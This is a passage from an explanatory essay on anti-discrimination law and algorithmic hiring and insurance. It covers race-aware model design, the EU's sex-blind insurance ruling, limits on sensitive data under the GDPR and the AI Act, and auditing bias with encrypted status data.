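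The Office of Legal Counsel takes the stricter view that even neutral actions are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance. This fits poorly with the office's third limit. If a firm refuses to adopt a test that it knows is equally good and has less unequal results, the office would treat the refusal as a sign of discrimination. If the firm adopts the test because the results are less unequal, it has arguably acted to alter racial balance. A defender of the opinion could reply that the firm is removing a pointless barrier. That distinction is sensible, but it means designers may sometimes choose a rule with its racial effects in mind.

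### What designers may do with status

The law professor Pauline Kim makes a related argument about algorithms in "Race-Aware Algorithms" (2022). She holds that many race-aware steps, such as looking for unrepresentative data or a badly chosen outcome to predict, are ways to avoid discriminating. People often describe any attempt to reduce a model's racial disparities as affirmative action, which needs a special justification. Kim thinks this assumes that the original model was a fair and neutral baseline. Designers choose the data, the outcome to predict, the inputs and the method, and different reasonable choices favor different people, so no applicant has a right to the first version. She accepts that some race-aware steps, such as fixed quotas, do treat individuals differently by race and need justification.

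In an earlier article on auditing algorithms, Kim used the same idea to limit the reach of Ricci. The firefighters had studied for months for an exam under rules the city had announced, and the city threw out the results once it knew who had done best. A firm that audits its model and changes it for future applicants does not upset expectations in that way.

Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang are less confident that courts will agree. In "Affirmative Algorithms" (2020), they warn that judges who distrust any use of race may treat many methods for making algorithms fairer as racial preferences. They look for a defense in cases about government contracts, such as the one in which the Supreme Court struck down Richmond's program. Under those cases, a public body may use race to remedy discrimination if it has evidence of that discrimination and the remedy is in proportion to the evidence. Suppose a public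 agency's records prove that managers marked Black applicants down 10 points. Ho and Xiang's approach could support a correction of about 10 points that ends when the effect does, but not a correction based only on Black people being underrepresented among the staff. This defense has survived the recent rulings, at least formally, because the Court repeated in *Louisiana v. Callais* that remedying specific, identified instances of illegal discrimination is a compelling reason to use race.

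The table applies these arguments to a private US employer that finds its hiring model turning away more women than men.

| What the firm does next | Does an applicant's own sex affect her result? | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces biased managers' ratings with a better measure of work | No | Safest, since the change has a reason apart from sex |
| Picks another model that is equally accurate and has a smaller gap | No | Lawful on Kim's view; open to challenge if courts treat the aim of reducing a gap as discrimination |
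| Trains with sex, then enters the same value for everyone | No | Unsettled |
| Sets a lower threshold for women | Yes | Probably illegal under the 1991 ban on different cut-offs |
| Discards the results after seeing who won | Yes, in effect | Illegal without the strong evidence that Ricci requires |

Kim's argument is most persuasive for the first two rows. For the third, a defender can say that no applicant's result depends on her sex and that the firm used sex in training only to remove its influence, as Yang and Dobbie argue about race. An opponent can say that the firm still used sex to build the formula. The formula satisfies the equation for blindness, which supports the defender, but courts don't have to adopt that equation. Hellman has also defended models that use race to decide which other facts to consider, for instance because frequent changes of address predict reoffending in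 one group but not in another. She thinks this need not be disparate treatment. But changing only the race entry can change a person's score, so such a model fails the equation, and a court committed to blindness would probably reject it.

Algorithms may also make the second row more common. In Callais the majority said that computers can now generate large numbers of maps, so a challenger should be able to find one that serves the state's goals with better racial balance, if it exists. If a state's own program produced maps with majority-minority districts and the state rejected them without a valid reason, the majority added, that would support an inference of racial motive. Since many models can fit the same data about equally well, an applicant could make a similar case against a firm whose own tests had found an equally accurate model with a smaller gap. But the Office of Legal Counsel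 would let the firm win if the alternative's cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable. In Höltgen and Oliver's New York example, the blind model was very slightly less accurate, and a firm could count even that difference as a loss of effectiveness.

### Sex-blind insurance in Europe

The European Union has required blindness in insurance, where sex is an excellent predictor of risk. A 2004 directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but let countries exempt insurers whose accurate statistics showed that sex affected the risk. A Belgian consumer group, Test-Achats, challenged the exemption, and in March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down, with effect from December 21, 2012. Without disputing the statistics, the judges reasoned that the directive's goal was equal treatment and that an exception with no end date would allow countries to put off that goal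 forever.

If men cost a car insurer an average of €1,200 a year and women €800, and half the customers are women, then under the ruling the insurer needs to charge everyone €1,000. Women pay €200 more than their group's average cost and men pay €200 less. People who value accuracy will think the ruling unfair to careful women, while those who object to paying for the driving of others of their sex will think it overdue.

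Insurers may still use other facts that predict claims. The European Commission's guidance after the ruling allowed them to consider engine size, for example, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. It also let them keep collecting data on sex, for example to estimate the overall cost of their customers, as long as sex didn't affect an individual's price. But suppose 90 percent of nurses are women, 90 percent of builders are men, and neither job affects driving. An insurer that prices by occupation will charge nurses €840 and builders €1,160, which restores most of the difference. The economist Stephen McDonald (2015) found signs of this among young British drivers after the ruling took effect. To tell whether an occupation predicts accidents by itself or only because of its mix of men and women, a regulator needs data on sex.

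### Limits on sensitive data

European law makes that check harder for race. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids organizations from processing certain kinds of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Sex and age are not on the list, so an employer can audit its hiring model for bias against women fairly easily but may lack the data to do the same for ethnic minorities or disabled people.

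The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, created an exception for companies that provide "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many tools for hiring and credit. They may process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A company must show that other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from being passed to others, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. In November 2025 the Commission proposed widening the exception to cover other AI systems and the organizations that use them.

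In the United States, mortgage lenders must ask applicants for their race and sex and report the answers to regulators, but federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask people applying for car loans or credit cards. When regulators wanted to check car loans for discrimination, they had to guess borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses. The ban on asking protects borrowers from prejudiced lenders, but it also makes discrimination harder to detect.

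### Auditing with encrypted data

In "Blind Justice: Fairness with Encrypted Sensitive Attributes" (2018), Niki Kilbertus and colleagues proposed a way to check for bias while keeping people's status hidden. Each person gives the firm the ordinary facts openly but splits the status entry into two numbers, one for the firm and one for a regulator, that reveal nothing separately. The firm and the regulator then use cryptographic methods called secure multi-party computation to calculate totals without either learning anyone's status.

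Suppose the call center invites Anna, Ben and Clara, and that women count as 1 and men as 0. Each applicant's device gives the firm a random number from 0 to 99, then gives the regulator the number that makes the two add up to the applicant's 1 or 0, ignoring hundreds.

| | Firm's number | Regulator's number | Sum, ignoring hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 37 | 64 | 1 |
| Ben | 82 | 18 | 0 |
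| Clara | 5 | 96 | 1 |
| Total, ignoring hundreds | 24 | 78 | 2 |

The firm sees 37, 82 and 5, which are random, so it can learn nothing from them, and neither can the regulator from its own numbers. If each adds up its own column and they compare only the totals, they learn that the firm invited two women. Doing the same for everyone who applied gives the number of women applicants, and so the women's invitation rate.

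Kilbertus and colleagues could also use more elaborate calculations to train a model to meet a chosen standard of fairness on the hidden data, and to let a person check that the firm had used the approved model in her case. Recruiters and engineers would never see the status entry.

Under this method, the firm and the regulator can still recover everyone's status if they pool their numbers. A total for a very small group can reveal a member's status, and applicants may refuse to answer or may lie. Encryption also can't stop the firm from guessing an applicant's sex from the women's chess club on her CV. It doesn't resolve the dispute about training either, because a model trained on encrypted status has still used status. Opponents of that practice have the same reason to object even if no engineer can read the entries.

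### Blind decisions and informed audits

A firm can make decisions blind to protected status and still use that status to audit them. The equation limits what may affect a decision about an applicant, and an audit counts the decisions afterward. New York City already requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly audit and publish how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, though it doesn't require any particular result. The law has not had much effect so far. Researchers who looked at 391 employers in early 2024 found audits posted by only 18, partly because the law lets employers decide whether it covers their tool.

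Defenders of blindness who distrust officials should welcome such audits, and encrypting the counts and publishing no names would ease much of the worry about sorting citizens into blocs. The Office of Legal Counsel objects that requiring employers to study their results by race brings race into the evaluation of nearly every practice. It does, but an employer can study past results without using any applicant's race to decide on her application.

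The harder conflict arises when an audit finds a gap and the firm changes its rule in response. The new rule may be blind, but the firm chose it partly for its effect on a group. That is legal if the law requires only blindness, but not if it requires indifference to such effects. Under a law requiring indifference, the firm could still count outcomes by group, repair a faulty measure or discipline a biased manager. But if two models were equally accurate and one rejected far fewer Black applicants, the firm would need some other reason to choose that one.
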